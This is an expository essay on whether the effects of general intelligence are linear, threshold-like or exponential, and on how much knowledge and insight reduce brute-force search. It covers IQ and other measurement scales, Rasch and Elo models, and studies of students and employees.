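# Whether the effects of general intelligence are nonlinear, and whether brute-force search can replace insight

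## The two questions and the terms they use

Psychologists use "general intelligence" to mean whatever makes a person who does well on one kind of mental task likely to do well on others. Psychologists and economists ask whether each added step of measured ability raises a person's achievement by the same amount as the step before, by less, or by more. Computer scientists ask whether a person or machine that can try a very large number of possibilities still needs a way to tell which ones are worth trying. These two questions have largely separate literatures, but one idea about how problem solving works connects them.

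### Ability, scores and correlations

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman compared pupils' performance in six areas at an English village school, including classics, mathematics and telling musical pitches apart, and found that every pair of areas correlated positively. *Problem-Solving and Intelligence*, by Hambrick, Burgoyne and Altmann, reproduces his correlations, which range from 0.83 between classics and French to 0.40 between pitch and music. General mental ability, or g, is the common factor behind such positive correlations. In *Hive Mind*, the economist Garett Jones compares g to an army recruit's total score in a decathlon, which hides his particular strengths but predicts fairly well how he will do at lifting and carrying tasks outside the ten events. Jones says g summarizes 40 to 50 percent of the differences between people on a modern IQ test. It is a statistical summary,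 and its cause is disputed. Spearman thought it was a single capacity, but Godfrey Thomson soon replied that many small, independent abilities would produce the same correlations if each test drew on an overlapping sample of them.

An IQ score gives a person's rank, not an amount of intelligence. Test makers give a test to a large sample of people, rank the raw results and fit them to a normal distribution with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. Someone who outscores about 84 percent of the sample gets 115, someone who outscores about 98 percent gets 130, and a score of 160 marks roughly one person in 32,000. Like a runner's finishing place, which leaves out the seconds between runners, an IQ score doesn't show how far apart two people are in intelligence. This complicates every claim about whether the effects of IQ are linear.

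The standard deviation (SD) is the usual unit for how widely values spread around their average. If a bus ride takes 30 minutes on average with an SD of 5 minutes, and the times follow a bell curve, then about two rides in three take between 25 and 35 minutes and about one in forty takes more than 40. On IQ tests, one SD is 15 points.

A correlation is a number between −1 and 1 that describes how closely two measures move together. In Jones's examples, the relation is nearly perfect for the heights of identical twins, strong for the body mass index of identical twins raised apart, moderate for sex and height (with many exceptions), and weak for height and IQ. When both measures are in SD units, the correlation is also the slope of the straight line that best fits the data. A straight line has the same slope everywhere, so we can't tell from the correlation alone whether the true relation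 is curved.

A validity coefficient is the correlation between a predictor, such as a test score, and the outcome it is meant to predict. A bakery could compute one by giving applicants an arithmetic test and correlating their scores with supervisors' ratings a year later. In the older research that Hambrick and colleagues summarise, the average validity coefficient of g for job performance is about 0.50. At that value, a worker one SD higher in g performs half an SD better on average. The square of the coefficient, 0.25, is the share of the variance in performance that g accounts for.

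Range restriction is the weakening of a correlation when researchers observe only people selected on the predictor. Height helps a lot in basketball, but it is much less useful for telling good players from the rest in a professional league, where nearly everyone is very tall. Suppose a test correlates at 0.50 with performance among all applicants, and a firm hires so selectively that its staff's scores are only half as spread out as the applicants'. If the relation is linear, with equal scatter around the line, the correlation among the staff falls to about 0.28, even though an extra point of ability still improves performance by the same amount. A low correlation among surgeons or professors therefore does not prove that ability has stopped mattering to their performance.

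### Four shapes

A relation between ability and performance is linear if equal steps in ability bring equal gains in performance, concave if they bring shrinking gains, and convex if they bring growing ones. An exponential relation is a convex one in which equal steps multiply performance by a constant factor. The threshold hypothesis is the claim that above some level, often put at IQ 120, more ability makes no difference. The table gives an invented example of each for one kind of output, in arbitrary units, with the average person at 10.

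| Shape | Rule in this example | IQ 100 | IQ 130 | IQ 160 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | every 30 points add 10 units | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Threshold | linear up to IQ 120, flat above it | 10 | 16.7 | 16.7 |
| Concave | each 30 points add half as much as the previous 30 | 10 | 20 | 25 |
| Exponential | every 30 points double the output | 10 | 20 | 40 |

Three of the four rules give the same answer for a person at IQ 130 but different answers at 160, where there are very few people to observe. This is a large part of why the question has been hard to settle. The columns show averages. If ability accounts for a quarter of the variance, individuals scatter widely around any of these curves, and many people at 130 will outproduce someone at 160 even if the exponential rule is correct.

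Large ratios are weak evidence of an exponential effect, because even under the linear rule the person at 160 produces three times as much as the person at 100. An exponential effect can also be small, so a claim of one needs to specify how fast output grows. If 30 points multiplied output by 1.1 instead of 2, the three people would produce 10, 11 and 12.1 units, which nobody could distinguish from a straight line in real data.

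*Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* uses "linear" differently, to describe the assumption that one scale can rank all intelligent beings. That assumption is separate from the question of how much effect each step on the scale has.

### Searching for a solution

A combination lock illustrates the terms of the second question. Davidson (2006) considers one with 64,000 possible combinations (three numbers from a dial of forty). These combinations are the search space, the set of all candidate solutions. The verifier is the procedure for checking whether a candidate is a solution, which here is pulling on the shackle. Brute-force search means generating and testing candidates with little or no knowledge of which are promising. At five tries a minute, opening the lock this way takes up to 213 hours, or 27 working days, and about half that on average.

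If the thief knows one of the three numbers, only 1,600 combinations remain, and the worst case falls to five hours and twenty minutes. With two numbers known, it falls to eight minutes. Each known number divides the worst-case time by forty, whereas a second thief working through half the list on an identical lock would only halve it. Knowing a number is an example of domain knowledge, which is information about a particular field that removes or reorders candidates before anyone tests them. A heuristic is a fallible rule about which candidates to try first or skip, such as starting with the numbers at which the dial feels slightly stiff. A careful thief keeps the rest of the list in case the heuristic fails.

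Davidson also reports that Liam Bowen combined modular arithmetic, the arithmetic of remainders, with knowledge of how the lock works. This cut the worst case from 64,000 tries to 100, and the average time to ten minutes. Insight here means finding a rule or a restatement of the problem that removes most of the search space at once. Such a rule is an insight for the person who first works it out, but domain knowledge for anyone who reads about it afterwards.

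A purer case comes from the computer scientists Allen Newell and Simon, in *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*, their 1975 Turing Award lecture. Two diagonally opposite corners are cut off a chessboard, and the task is to cover the remaining 62 squares with 31 tiles, each the size of two adjacent squares. Trying every arrangement would eventually show that no covering exists, but it is much quicker to notice that the missing corners are the same colour. Each tile covers one light and one dark square, and the board now has two more squares of one colour than the other, so the tiles cannot cover it. Roitblat, in *AI Is No Match for the Quirks of Human Intelligence*, describes insight problems as ones where a step-by-step procedure either fails or is extremely tedious, and the solver succeeds by restructuring the problem. Newell and Simon were more guarded, suggesting that restructuring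 may only move the search from possible coverings to possible ways of describing the board.

Psychologists have also used "insight" more loosely. Newell, Shaw and Simon (1958), in *Elements of a Theory of Human Problem Solving*, found two meanings in the literature, the suddenness of a discovery and a grasp of the problem's structure. They also noted that a solver who makes no visible errors may be making them in his head. Only the second meaning, a grasp of structure, is relevant to how much searching an insight saves.

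Newell and colleagues drew their own evidence from the Logic Theorist, an early program that searched for proofs in symbolic logic. It worked backwards from the statement to be proved and tried substitutions only in the roughly one-tenth of known theorems that resembled it. It proved 38 of 52 theorems from a standard textbook, about half of them in under a minute each. Newell and colleagues estimated that their main exhaustive alternative would need hundreds or even thousands of years to find proofs that the program found in a few minutes. This estimate is for one algorithm on a 1950s computer, so the ratio between the two times is more informative than the number of years.

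A smaller experiment with the same program is more direct evidence, because it changed only what the program had in memory. With all the earlier theorems stored, the Logic Theorist proved one theorem in a single step, in about ten seconds. With the axioms and one helpful earlier theorem, the proof took three steps and fifteen minutes. With the axioms alone, the program found no proof.

### Why the two questions belong together

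Newell and Simon defined a problem as a test for solutions together with a generator of candidates. If the generator offers B options at each step and a solution lies D steps deep, the tree of possibilities has B^D branches, which soon become too many for any machine to search. They held that intelligence consists in using whatever structure the problem has to limit that growth. Hambrick and colleagues start from mental testing and reach a similar view. They argue that the ability to solve problems is the essence of intelligence, and they draw on Newell and Simon's picture of problem solving as search.

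Together, these views suggest the hypothesis that equal gains in g reduce the work of solving a problem exponentially. Suppose that people with higher g rule out bad candidates slightly earlier, so that one solver seriously considers two options at each step and another considers three. On a ten-step problem, the first faces 1,024 sequences and the second 59,049, about 58 times as many. On a twenty-step problem, the ratio exceeds 3,300. More generally, if a fixed gain in ability divides the options per step by a factor c, it divides the total work on a problem of D steps by c^D. The effect would therefore be steeper on longer problems. A solver without the added ability could make up for it by brute force, but would need c^D times as many tries.

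The arithmetic is correct, but each of its premises could be false. The most doubtful is that the verifier gives feedback only at the end. If the lock clicked at every correct number, a thief would need at most 40 tries for each of the three numbers, or 120 instead of 64,000, and being a better guesser would help little. Many real tasks give partial feedback like this.

It is also uncertain whether g does the ruling out. Newell and Simon attributed much of a chess master's skill to about 50,000 stored patterns, which let the master recognise a good move without searching for it. People with quite different test scores might acquire such patterns through years of study. Newell and Simon also observed that when solutions are scattered at random, no solver can do better than another except by luck.

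Even if the hypothesis is true of work, it need not be true of achievement. A person who needs a fifty-eighth of the search does not usually earn 58 times the salary or finish 58 times as many projects, because much of any job is not search. The hypothesis does make two testable predictions. The advantage of ability should widen as problems get longer and feedback gets scarcer, and the number of blind tries needed to match a knowledgeable solver should multiply with each added step.

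On the linear view of general intelligence, an added point of ability is worth about the same at every level. Defenders of the threshold hypothesis think it is worth nothing once a person is bright enough. K. Anders Ericsson, a psychologist who studied expertise, held that IQ matters for beginners but that its influence virtually disappears among expert performers. Hambrick and colleagues reply that ability still predicts performance after long experience, and that even within the top 1 percent, people with higher scores tend to accomplish more. Proponents of an exponential effect expect each added point to multiply what a person can do.

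On the second question, Newell and Simon warned against relying on brute force, even with the fastest computers, to make up for a generator that does not select which candidates to produce. The opposite view is that enough computing power, combined with a reliable verifier, can replace most knowledge. An intermediate position is that search and knowledge can substitute for each other, but how much of one is needed to replace the other depends on the problem.

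## How the measurement scale affects the shape of the relation

Whether a relation is a straight line or a curve depends on the units along both axes. Under the exponential rule in the table of four shapes, people at IQ 100, 130 and 160 produce 10, 20 and 40 units of output. If a test maker relabels those three scores as 1, 2 and 4, and relabels the scores in between to match, nobody's rank or output changes, but the relation becomes a straight line, with output equal to ten times the score. The same relabelling makes the linear rule, with outputs of 10, 20 and 30, concave, because the second step on the new scale is twice as long as the first but adds the same output.

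Whether such a relabelling is legitimate depends on the type of scale. *Absolutely Zero Evidence* (2018) sets out the usual types. On an ordinal scale, such as the order of finish in a race, only the order carries information, so any relabelling that keeps the order keeps the meaning. On an interval scale, such as degrees Fahrenheit, equal differences mean the same thing everywhere, so the only harmless changes are moving the zero and stretching the scale by a constant factor, as in converting to Celsius. A ratio scale, such as length, also has a true zero, so "twice as much" makes sense. Taking logarithms of an interval scale produces what the paper calls a "rubber scale", on which the size of the unit varies from place to place.

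*Response to Moffat's Comment on "Towards Meaningful Statements in IR Evaluation"* (2022), a paper about how to evaluate search engines, repeats the test that a scale is not an interval scale if it would serve its purpose just as well with every value squared or cubed. By this test, IQ is ordinal for most of its uses. For example, a school that admits every child who scores above 130 would admit the same children if it cubed all the scores and the cut-off.

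Some claims hold under any rescaling of IQ that keeps people in the same order. If output is flat above IQ 120, it stays flat above whatever number replaces 120, so researchers can test the threshold hypothesis with ranks alone. They can also test whether the gap between the same two groups of people is wider on a long problem than on a short one, which requires choosing how to count success but doesn't require a unit of ability. Claims that the relation is linear, concave, convex or exponential do require one.

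The scale used for the outcome also affects the shape of the relation. If three people one SD apart in intelligence earn 30,000, 36,000 and 43,200 dollars, each step multiplies earnings by 1.2, and the relation is exponential. Economists often use the logarithm of earnings, which puts the same three people on a straight line. Dollars, at least, are a natural scale, because they are what people spend.

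### How an IQ score gets its bell curve

*Binet's Error* explains that test makers judge an item's difficulty by the proportion of people who answer it correctly. This proportion shows which items are harder for a particular population, but not how much more thinking they take.

The earliest IQ was a quotient. The German psychologist William Stern divided a child's mental age (the age at which the average child does as well) by the child's actual age. A six-year-old who performed like a nine-year-old would score 150 after multiplication by 100. The quotient is not a true ratio scale because its unit is a year of mental growth, and as *The importance of low IQ to early diagnosis of autism* points out, equal values at different ages are not psychologically identical. Psychologists later replaced the quotient with a comparison against people of the same age.

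*A test-retest dataset for assessing long-term reliability of brain morphology* reports IQs for 61 students who took Raven's Advanced Progressive Matrices, a set of 36 puzzles in which the test-taker finds the missing piece of a pattern. The researchers converted the number solved into an IQ using the mean (22.17) and SD (5.60) of another group of undergraduates. A student who solves 28 gets 100 + 15 × (28 − 22.17)/5.60, or about 116. Each additional puzzle solved adds about 2.7 IQ points, whatever the student's score, and a perfect score gives an IQ of about 137.

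IQ scores come from ranking people and fitting the ranks to a normal curve, so equal steps in percentile are unequal steps in IQ. Someone who moves from the 50th to the 60th percentile gains 4 points, while someone who moves from the 89th to the 99th gains 16, though each has overtaken a tenth of the population. Measuring ability by rarity makes IQ points near the top look larger. Scores above 130 are about 7 times as rare as scores above 115, and the next two steps of 15 points multiply rarity by about 17 and 43. Counting puzzles solved can make the same points look smaller, because on many tests the top few IQ points correspond to only one or two more correct answers. People who disagree about whether an IQ point is worth more or less "real" intelligence at the top are often just using different scales.

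The normal distribution of IQ scores doesn't show whether the influences on ability add or multiply. If many small genetic and environmental influences add up, ability will be roughly normally distributed. If they multiply, so that one bad component greatly lowers the total, the distribution will be skewed, with a long upper tail. But the logarithm of a product is a sum, so people can rank in the same order under both accounts, and a test publisher who forces scores into a normal curve will report the same IQs in either case.

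Whether the points on a test are all the same size matters in practice because school psychologists in the United States often diagnose learning disabilities by looking for large gaps between a pupil's scores on different tests. A gap of 15 points has a fixed meaning only if the points have a fixed size. Beaujean, Benson and colleagues (2018), in *A Misuse of IQ Scores*, reject the most common version of the method, partly because it "requires test scores have properties that they fundamentally lack".

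### The Rasch model and chess ratings

The Danish mathematician Georg Rasch proposed a model that seems to offer a better unit. It gives every person an ability θ and every test item a difficulty b, and places both on one scale. The odds that the person solves the item, meaning the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, are

odds = exp(θ − b).

When ability equals difficulty, the odds of success are 1, which is a chance of one half. Each added unit of ability, called a logit, multiplies the odds by about 2.72 for any item and any starting level.

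| Ability minus difficulty | Odds of success | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.05 | 4.7% |
| −2 | 0.14 | 11.9% |
| −1 | 0.37 | 26.9% |
| 0 | 1 | 50.0% |
| +1 | 2.7 | 73.1% |
| +2 | 7.4 | 88.1% |
| +3 | 20.1 | 95.3% |

In the Rasch model, the odds of success grow exponentially with ability. The effect on the chance of success depends on how hard the item is. For a person three units below an item's difficulty, one more unit of ability multiplies the chance by about 2.5. For a person two units above it, one more unit raises the chance only from 88 to 95 percent. The same ability appears to have growing returns on hard problems and shrinking returns on easy ones.

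The exponential in the model odds = exp(θ − b), where θ is ability and b is difficulty, is not yet evidence that intelligence has exponential effects. If we write A for exp(θ) and D for exp(b), the model becomes odds = A/D, which makes identical predictions but has odds proportional to ability. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) reports that some researchers think a statement such as "this student's odds are twice that student's" is meaningful and gives the scale a real unit. Others reply that any order-preserving transformation of the ability scores yields an equally valid model, so the logit is only convenient. Each side is partly right, because the ratio of two people's odds is a fact about their answers, but calling the logarithm of that ratio "the difference in ability" is a choice.

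*An Anchored Logistic Family for Bounded Trait Measurement and Growth* (2026) makes the same point about item response theory, the family of models that includes Rasch's. These models separate a person's ability from the particular items on the test, but leave the scale's zero and unit to convention. In the paper's example, an examinee with a total score of 3 solved 0.600 of the items, is 0.391 of the way up a bounded ability scale, and has a percentile rank of 0.227 in the group. Each number is a reasonable measure of how well the person did, but the first is above the middle of its scale and the other two are below.

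The Rasch model makes the testable claim that a person with twice another's odds of solving an easy item also has twice the other's odds on a hard one. Real tests fit this only roughly, because some items separate strong from weak solvers more sharply than others and because people can guess on multiple-choice questions. The model doesn't specify how far apart people are, so that has to be estimated from data. If one SD of the population spans one logit, a person at IQ 145 has 20 times the average person's odds on every item, compared with 4.5 times if it spans half a logit.

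Chess ratings have the same form, with an opponent in place of the test item. In the Elo system, a player with a 400-point advantage is expected to score ten points for every one the opponent scores. A 100-point advantage means odds of about 1.8 to 1, or 64 percent of the points. The system assumes that odds multiply along a chain, so if Anna has 10 to 1 odds against Ben and Ben has 10 to 1 odds against Carl, Anna should have 100 to 1 odds against Carl. Games between Anna and Carl can disprove this assumption, but no game can disprove that 400 points multiply the odds by ten, because that is true by definition.

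The Elo scale is defined so that a fixed gain in points multiplies a player's expected odds of winning by a fixed factor. The exponential relation between Elo points and odds is therefore not evidence that chess skill has exponential effects. If each extra standard deviation of g, each extra year of study or each doubling of computing time added a fixed number of Elo points, that would be a discovery, because these quantities are measured independently of the rating system and each such increase would multiply the odds by a fixed factor.

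### Curves that steepen although the relation is linear

Even when the scale is fixed, the common practice of plotting average ability against earnings rank can make a linear relation look curved. Suppose we replace each person's earnings with the normal score of their rank, which is the number of SDs above average at which that rank would fall on a bell curve. Suppose also that ability and these scores are jointly normal with a correlation of 0.4, so their relation is linear. The average ability of people at any earnings rank, in SDs above the mean, is then 0.4 times the normal score of that rank.

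The normal scores of the top 1 percent of earners average 2.67, so their ability averages +1.07 SD, or IQ 116. The next 1 percent average 2.18, which gives +0.87 SD. Moving up one percentile therefore goes with about 3 extra points of IQ at the very top, but only 0.15 points in the middle of the distribution. On a chart with earnings percentiles along the bottom, average ability rises gently across most of the range and steeply at both ends. The bend comes entirely from the percentile scale, which gives every 1 percent of earners the same width, even though those at the ends of the bell curve are spread over a much wider range of scores than those in the middle. Someone who didn't know how the chart was made might mistake the bend for an exponential effect.

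Such a chart should therefore be compared with a curve that steepens at the top, and even a straight line would be a sign that the relation weakens there. This matters for the Nordic earnings registers, where researchers have plotted ability this way.

Looking only at extreme success can mislead in a similar way. Suppose ability and some outcome are again both normally distributed, with a correlation of 0.5, and success means reaching the top 0.1 percent on the outcome, which starts 3.09 SDs above the mean. People at a given level of ability are on average half as many SDs from the mean on the outcome, with an SD of √(1 − 0.25), or 0.87, around that average. To succeed, a person of average ability must therefore score 3.57 of these smaller SDs above the average for their ability, while a person at +3 SD must score only 1.84 above theirs.

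| Ability | Average outcome | Chance of reaching the top 0.1% | Compared with one SD lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| average | 0 | 0.02% | |
| +1 SD | +0.5 SD | 0.14% | 8 times |
| +2 SD | +1.0 SD | 0.8% | 6 times |
| +3 SD | +1.5 SD | 3.3% | 4 times |

The second column rises by the same amount in each row, while the third rises by large multiples. These multiples shrink from row to row, so the third column's growth is not strictly exponential. A person at +3 SD has roughly 180 times the average person's chance of reaching the top. A linear relation with a moderate correlation therefore predicts that very bright people will be dozens of times more likely to become eminent.

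The third column rises steeply, but people above +3 SD in ability are so rare that they fill only about one in fifteen of the places in the top 0.1 percent. The average ability of everyone in that top group is about +1.7 SD, or IQ 125. The same linear relation can therefore look like a threshold in a study that starts with eminent people, because most of their scores would be moderately high, and like an exponential in a study that starts with very high scorers, because their advantages would be enormous.

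### Scales with a true zero

Some psychologists have tried to avoid the problem by measuring mental performance in physical units. Jensen (2006) argues in *Clocking the Mind* that almost all quantitative research in psychology rests on rank orders, and that timing people's responses lets researchers move directly to a ratio scale. Time measured in seconds has a true zero and units of a fixed size. He regards any relation plotted in seconds as a fact of nature, whereas a relation between ranks could be an artefact of the scoring.

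*A Differential–Developmental Model (DDM)* describes an apparatus that Jensen designed to measure reaction time. A person holds down a home button surrounded by a semicircle of eight other buttons. When one of the eight lights up, the person lifts their finger and presses it as fast as possible. Reaction time runs from the light to the release of the home button, which separates the time spent deciding from the time spent moving the hand. In a harder version, three buttons light up, and the person must press the one farthest from the other two.

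Jensen concluded from such experiments that people differ more as a task becomes more complex, and that they differ more with practice unless the task puts a ceiling on performance. He called these the first two laws of individual differences. He held that rank scales could not firmly establish either law, because the comparison requires dividing the standard deviation by the mean, and that ratio is meaningless unless the scale has a true zero. The first law resembles the prediction that the advantage of ability grows on longer problems, but most of his tasks take a second or two and involve little or no search.

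*Increased intelligence is a myth (so far)* also calls for a ratio scale, but to measure gains from mental training. When people score higher after training, a rank-based test cannot show how much intelligence they have gained, so the most convincing proof of an increase would need a measure with a true zero.

Reaction time is a ratio scale of time, though, not of intelligence. A person who reacts in half the time is not necessarily twice as intelligent, and we would need to know how reaction time depends on g to convert one into the other. The same reactions can also be expressed as times or as rates, which are both ratio scales but space the results differently. Reaction times of 400, 300 and 200 milliseconds are equally spaced, but the corresponding rates of 2.5, 3.3 and 5 responses per second are not.

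Digit span, the longest string of digits a person can repeat, is another candidate scale, and it has a clear zero. But each extra digit multiplies the number of possible strings by ten, so someone could count the same improvement as one more digit or as ten times as many possible strings. Training also distorts the measure, since people who learn memory techniques can reach spans in the hundreds without getting better at anything else.

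The most ambitious collection of absolute measures is Wechsler (1935), in *The Range of Human Capacities*. David Wechsler, who later designed the IQ tests that carry his name, went through about ninety sets of data and, for each one, divided the measurement of the 999th person in every thousand by that of the 2nd. Stephenson's review of *The Range of Human Capacities* lists some of the ratios:

| Measure | Ratio of extremes |
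|---|---|
| Body temperature | 1.04 |
| Pulse rate | 1.86 |
| High jump | 2.02 |
| Intelligence quotient | 2.30 |
| Body weight | 2.44 |
| Card sorting | 2.50 |
| Hard learning (a substitution test) | 3.81 |

Wechsler concluded that people differ much less than we tend to think. In his view, a genius has only slightly more capacity than a superior person, but that slight advantage leads to vastly greater output.

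The ratios for body temperature and IQ are not meaningful, because they depend on an arbitrary choice of zero. If body temperature were measured in kelvins, which start at absolute zero, instead of Celsius or Fahrenheit, its ratio would be less than 1.01. On today's IQ scale, the 2nd and 999th persons would score about 57 and 143, a ratio of 2.5. If test makers had set the average at 200 instead of 100, the ratio would be 1.5.

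Stephenson admired Wechsler's book but thought Wechsler would have found very different numbers if he had looked further. On an intelligence test that University College in London gave to some 400 entrants each year, the lowest score was 50 and the highest 400, a ratio of eight. A longer test would have widened the ratio, because strong candidates were still answering questions after weak ones got stuck. Stephenson wrote that "all depends on what one takes to be 'units of amount'". He accepted Wechsler's ratios for bodily measurements but expected larger ones for purely mental work.

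Turkheimer, in *David Wechsler on cognitive capacity*, observes that Wechsler used "capacity" as a synonym for ability. Wechsler's figures measure what people can do now, not the most they could learn to do. His ratios therefore include the effects of practice and schooling, and we can't tell from them alone how far apart people are in general intelligence.

### How wide the human range is

People who forecast the progress of AI have revived Wechsler's question, because the width of the human range affects how long machines will take to cross it. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky has argued that the "village idiot" and Einstein are almost side by side on the scale of intelligence, with the chimpanzee and the mouse much farther away. *The range of human intelligence*, by the research group AI Impacts, argues that the human range is wide compared with the space below it. In one year of the Putnam,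 a mathematics competition for university students, a third of the entrants scored nothing and someone scored 100. AI Impacts also measures the range in an unusual way, by the effort engineers need to build a machine at each level. Chess programs took about forty years to climb from a rating of 1300 to 2800, and draughts programs took about as long to get from respectable amateur to world class. AI Impacts acknowledges that these cases are old and mostly board games.

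Some of the disagreement is only about units, as chess ratings show. If a player who moves at random is near 0 on the Elo scale, a typical player is at 1000 and Magnus Carlsen, the former world champion, is at 2850, then the gap in rating points from typical player to Carlsen is less than twice the gap from random to typical. The odds in favor of the stronger player are about 300 to 1 for the lower gap and 42,000 to 1 for the upper one, so one could also call the upper gap more than a hundred times as large. But odds are a poor measure of distance, because just two steps the size of the lower gap, each with odds of about 300 to 1, would take a typical player from 1000 to 3000, past Carlsen. Rating points add up across such steps, so they are better for comparing distances, while odds are better for predicting results.

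The same problem arises when learning is measured by counting trials on a simple task. In a 1960s experiment on picking the odd object out of a set, monkeys took 1,470 trials to learn the rule, children aged four to six took 760, and the best human learners took 138. The gap between the children and the best humans is slightly smaller than the gap between the monkeys and the children if measured by subtraction (622 trials against 710), but far larger if measured by division (a factor of 5.5 against 1.9). This is a single old study, and the children would have improved with age, but even with more data we would still have to choose between subtracting and dividing.

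The choice of tasks also affects how large differences in ability look. If we measure people by their ability to discover general relativity or prove famous conjectures, nearly everyone scores zero and the range looks infinite, but only because those tasks are at the edge of what any human can do. *Scaling laws vs individual differences* raises a similar concern that IQ tests can make small differences look big, because they use tasks on which people vary and leave out the far larger number that almost everyone, or no one, can do.

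*Scaling laws vs individual differences* tries to explain why human performance varies so much when brain size varies by less than a factor of two. In machine learning, a model's prediction error falls slowly as the model grows, so such a small difference in size should barely affect performance. One explanation is that many tasks become solvable within a narrow range of underlying skill, so a tiny improvement makes many more of them solvable. Another is that harmful mutations, rather than size, cause most of the differences. AI Impacts uses the mutation argument to limit its own conclusion. Breaking a random part can easily make a machine worse, but we learn little from this about how hard the machine was to design or how to improve it. AI Impacts also concedes that large gaps in performance may reflect learning or separate skills instead of general ability.

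The width of the human range has no single value. Ratios depend on the task and the unit, such as 2.5 for sorting cards and 8 for an entrance test, and the ratio for one task is a poor guide to the ratio for another. An IQ of 160 (+4 SD) doesn't show that someone is only 1.6 times as intelligent as the average person, who scores 100, because the score depends on the SD chosen for the scale. With an SD of 20 instead of 15, the same person would score 180.

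### Spearman's law of diminishing returns

Spearman also proposed a "law of diminishing returns", but it is about tests and doesn't settle whether the effects of general intelligence are nonlinear. Each test has a g loading, which is how strongly it relates to g, and according to the law, loadings fall as g rises. People with high g have more uneven profiles than people with low g, who tend to be weak at every kind of task if they are weak at one.

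Reynolds (2013), in *Interpreting the g Loadings of Intelligence Test Composite Scores*, tested this on the sample used to set norms for the Differential Ability Scales, a children's test. He divided the children, aged 5 to 17, into four age groups and modelled five composite scores, such as verbal ability and working memory. Curves that allowed the loadings to change with g fitted the data better than straight lines, and the loadings fell as g rose, though the bend for nonverbal reasoning was not statistically significant.

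Reynolds looked only at how g relates to test scores, so falling loadings do not mean that more g brings smaller gains in work or discovery. The finding also depends on the scale. If a test has too few hard items, scores will flatten at the top because able children run out of questions, and stretching the upper end of the scale would restore some of the slope.

If the law is true, test scores at high levels would reflect less g and more of whatever special skills the test includes. The link between scores and achievement could then weaken among the brightest people even if g mattered just as much for them. A study that finds a threshold therefore needs evidence that its test still measures g accurately above that threshold.

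## Studies of students, employees and high scorers

*Top 1 in 10,000* (Lubinski, Webb and colleagues, 2001) lists Howard Gardner, Donald MacKinnon and Joseph Renzulli among the researchers who have suggested an ability threshold. In *The IQ Threshold Hypothesis*, the psychologist Stewart-Williams calls the idea popular but apparently false. In *Intellectual Precocity*, Lubinski and Benbow (2021) argue that most of the research behind it could not have detected the effects of ability above the threshold. They think a fair test needs an ability test hard enough to distinguish among very able people, a large sample, several outcomes that are rare or have high ceilings, and enough years for people to become experts before researchers measure their achievements.

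Studies of employees rarely meet all these conditions, mainly because they measure performance by supervisors' ratings, which have a low ceiling. Long follow-ups of gifted children can meet them, but most of the children are volunteers.

### Testing for a curve

Coward and Sackett (1990) looked for curves in 174 studies of employees who had taken the General Aptitude Test Battery, which the US Employment Service developed and which has nine aptitude scales. The average study had 210 people. For each scale, a polynomial test first fits a straight line,

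performance = a + b × ability,

and then adds a squared term, c × ability². The curve is convex if c is positive and concave if it is negative. The second equation always fits at least as well as the first, because it can set c to zero, so the test asks whether the improvement is larger than chance would usually produce. Coward and Sackett found significant curvature about as often as chance predicts. With nine scales in each of 174 studies, chance alone would produce about 78 apparent curves at the usual 5 percent standard.

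A single study of 210 people could easily miss a real curve. Suppose a straight line accounts for 5 percent of the variance in performance, but output actually grows exponentially, doubling with every 30 points of IQ. Adding a squared term would explain only about another 0.3 percent of the variance, and with 210 people the gain must be about 1.8 percent to be statistically significant. The curve would be detected in about one such study in eight. But across 174 studies, that rate is well above the one in twenty expected by chance, so if most jobs had a curve of this size, it should have been visible in the combined results.

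That reasoning assumes that the rating reflects output accurately. A supervisor with a five-point form has to give the same top mark to workers who produce two and three times the average, which flattens the upper end of any convex relation. Employers also tend to hire people within a fairly narrow range of ability for each job, and a short stretch of a smooth curve is nearly straight. Coward and Sackett's result is therefore good evidence that hiring managers can treat the relation as linear, but weaker evidence that it is linear across the whole range of ability and output.

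Arneson, Sackett and Beatty (2011), in *Ability-performance relationships in education and employment settings*, argued that earlier research was not sensitive enough to detect departures from a straight line among the highest scorers. They compared two hypotheses, "more is better" and "good enough", in four large data sets. In all four, performance kept rising with ability throughout the range. The relation was also often stronger at the top than at the bottom, the opposite of what the "good enough" hypothesis predicts.

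The first finding holds on any scale that ranks people in the same order, but the second depends on the scale. If a test has too few hard questions, an extra point near the top reflects a larger difference in ability than one lower down. Performance would then rise more steeply per point near the top even if it rose evenly with ability. Arneson and colleagues therefore have stronger evidence against a threshold than for a convex relation.

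*Can You Ever Be Too Smart for Your Own Good?* (Brown, Wai and Chabris, 2021) is the largest test for curvature. It related ability in youth to later occupational, educational, health and social outcomes, using four cohort studies that followed representative samples from the United States and the United Kingdom, with 48,558 people in total and data going back to 1957. Linear terms explained between almost none and about a quarter of the variance, depending on the outcome. Nonlinear terms added 0.1 percent on average, and nearly all the larger nonlinear effects failed to replicate in other cohorts or survey waves. Brown and colleagues found no threshold and no sign that high ability does harm.

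Brown and colleagues found that the squared term added 0.1 percent to the variance explained, which rules out a steep exponential effect on a typical outcome but not a gentle one. If a straight line explains 5 percent of the variance and each SD of ability doubles the outcome, the squared term would add about 1.2 percent, twelve times what they found. It would add slightly less than 0.1 percent if each SD multiplied the outcome by 1.2. Even at that rate, a person six SDs above another would be three times as productive.

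The cohorts were also large enough to test for a threshold at IQ 120, but not for one much higher. If scores were normally distributed, about 4,400 of the 48,558 people would score above 120, about 66 above 145, and one or two above 160. If the benefits of ability levelled off or rose sharply beyond 145, a curve fitted to everyone would barely change.

Clearer Thinking, an organisation that publishes psychological tests and studies online, used its own data to compare people with low, average and high IQ. The correlations between IQ and various outcomes differed little across the three groups, except for the correlation with a score meant to identify good employees. This was one exception among many results, and Clearer Thinking considers its data mostly consistent with the findings of Brown and colleagues.

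### How strongly ability predicts job performance

A linear relationship can be steep or nearly flat. For decades, the standard estimate of the correlation between general cognitive ability and job performance was 0.51, a corrected figure that Schmidt and Hunter published in 1998. *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability and Job Performance* (Sackett et al., 2023) covers 153 samples from the current century, with 40,740 people, and reports an average observed correlation of 0.16, or 0.22 after corrections. Sackett's group had earlier reanalyzed twentieth-century data and obtained 0.31.

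The difference greatly changes the performance predicted for workers with very high IQs. If the relation is linear and the validity is 0.51, the average worker with an IQ of 145 performs 1.5 SD above the mean, better than about 94 percent of workers. If the validity is 0.22, the same worker performs 0.66 SD above the mean, better than about 75 percent.

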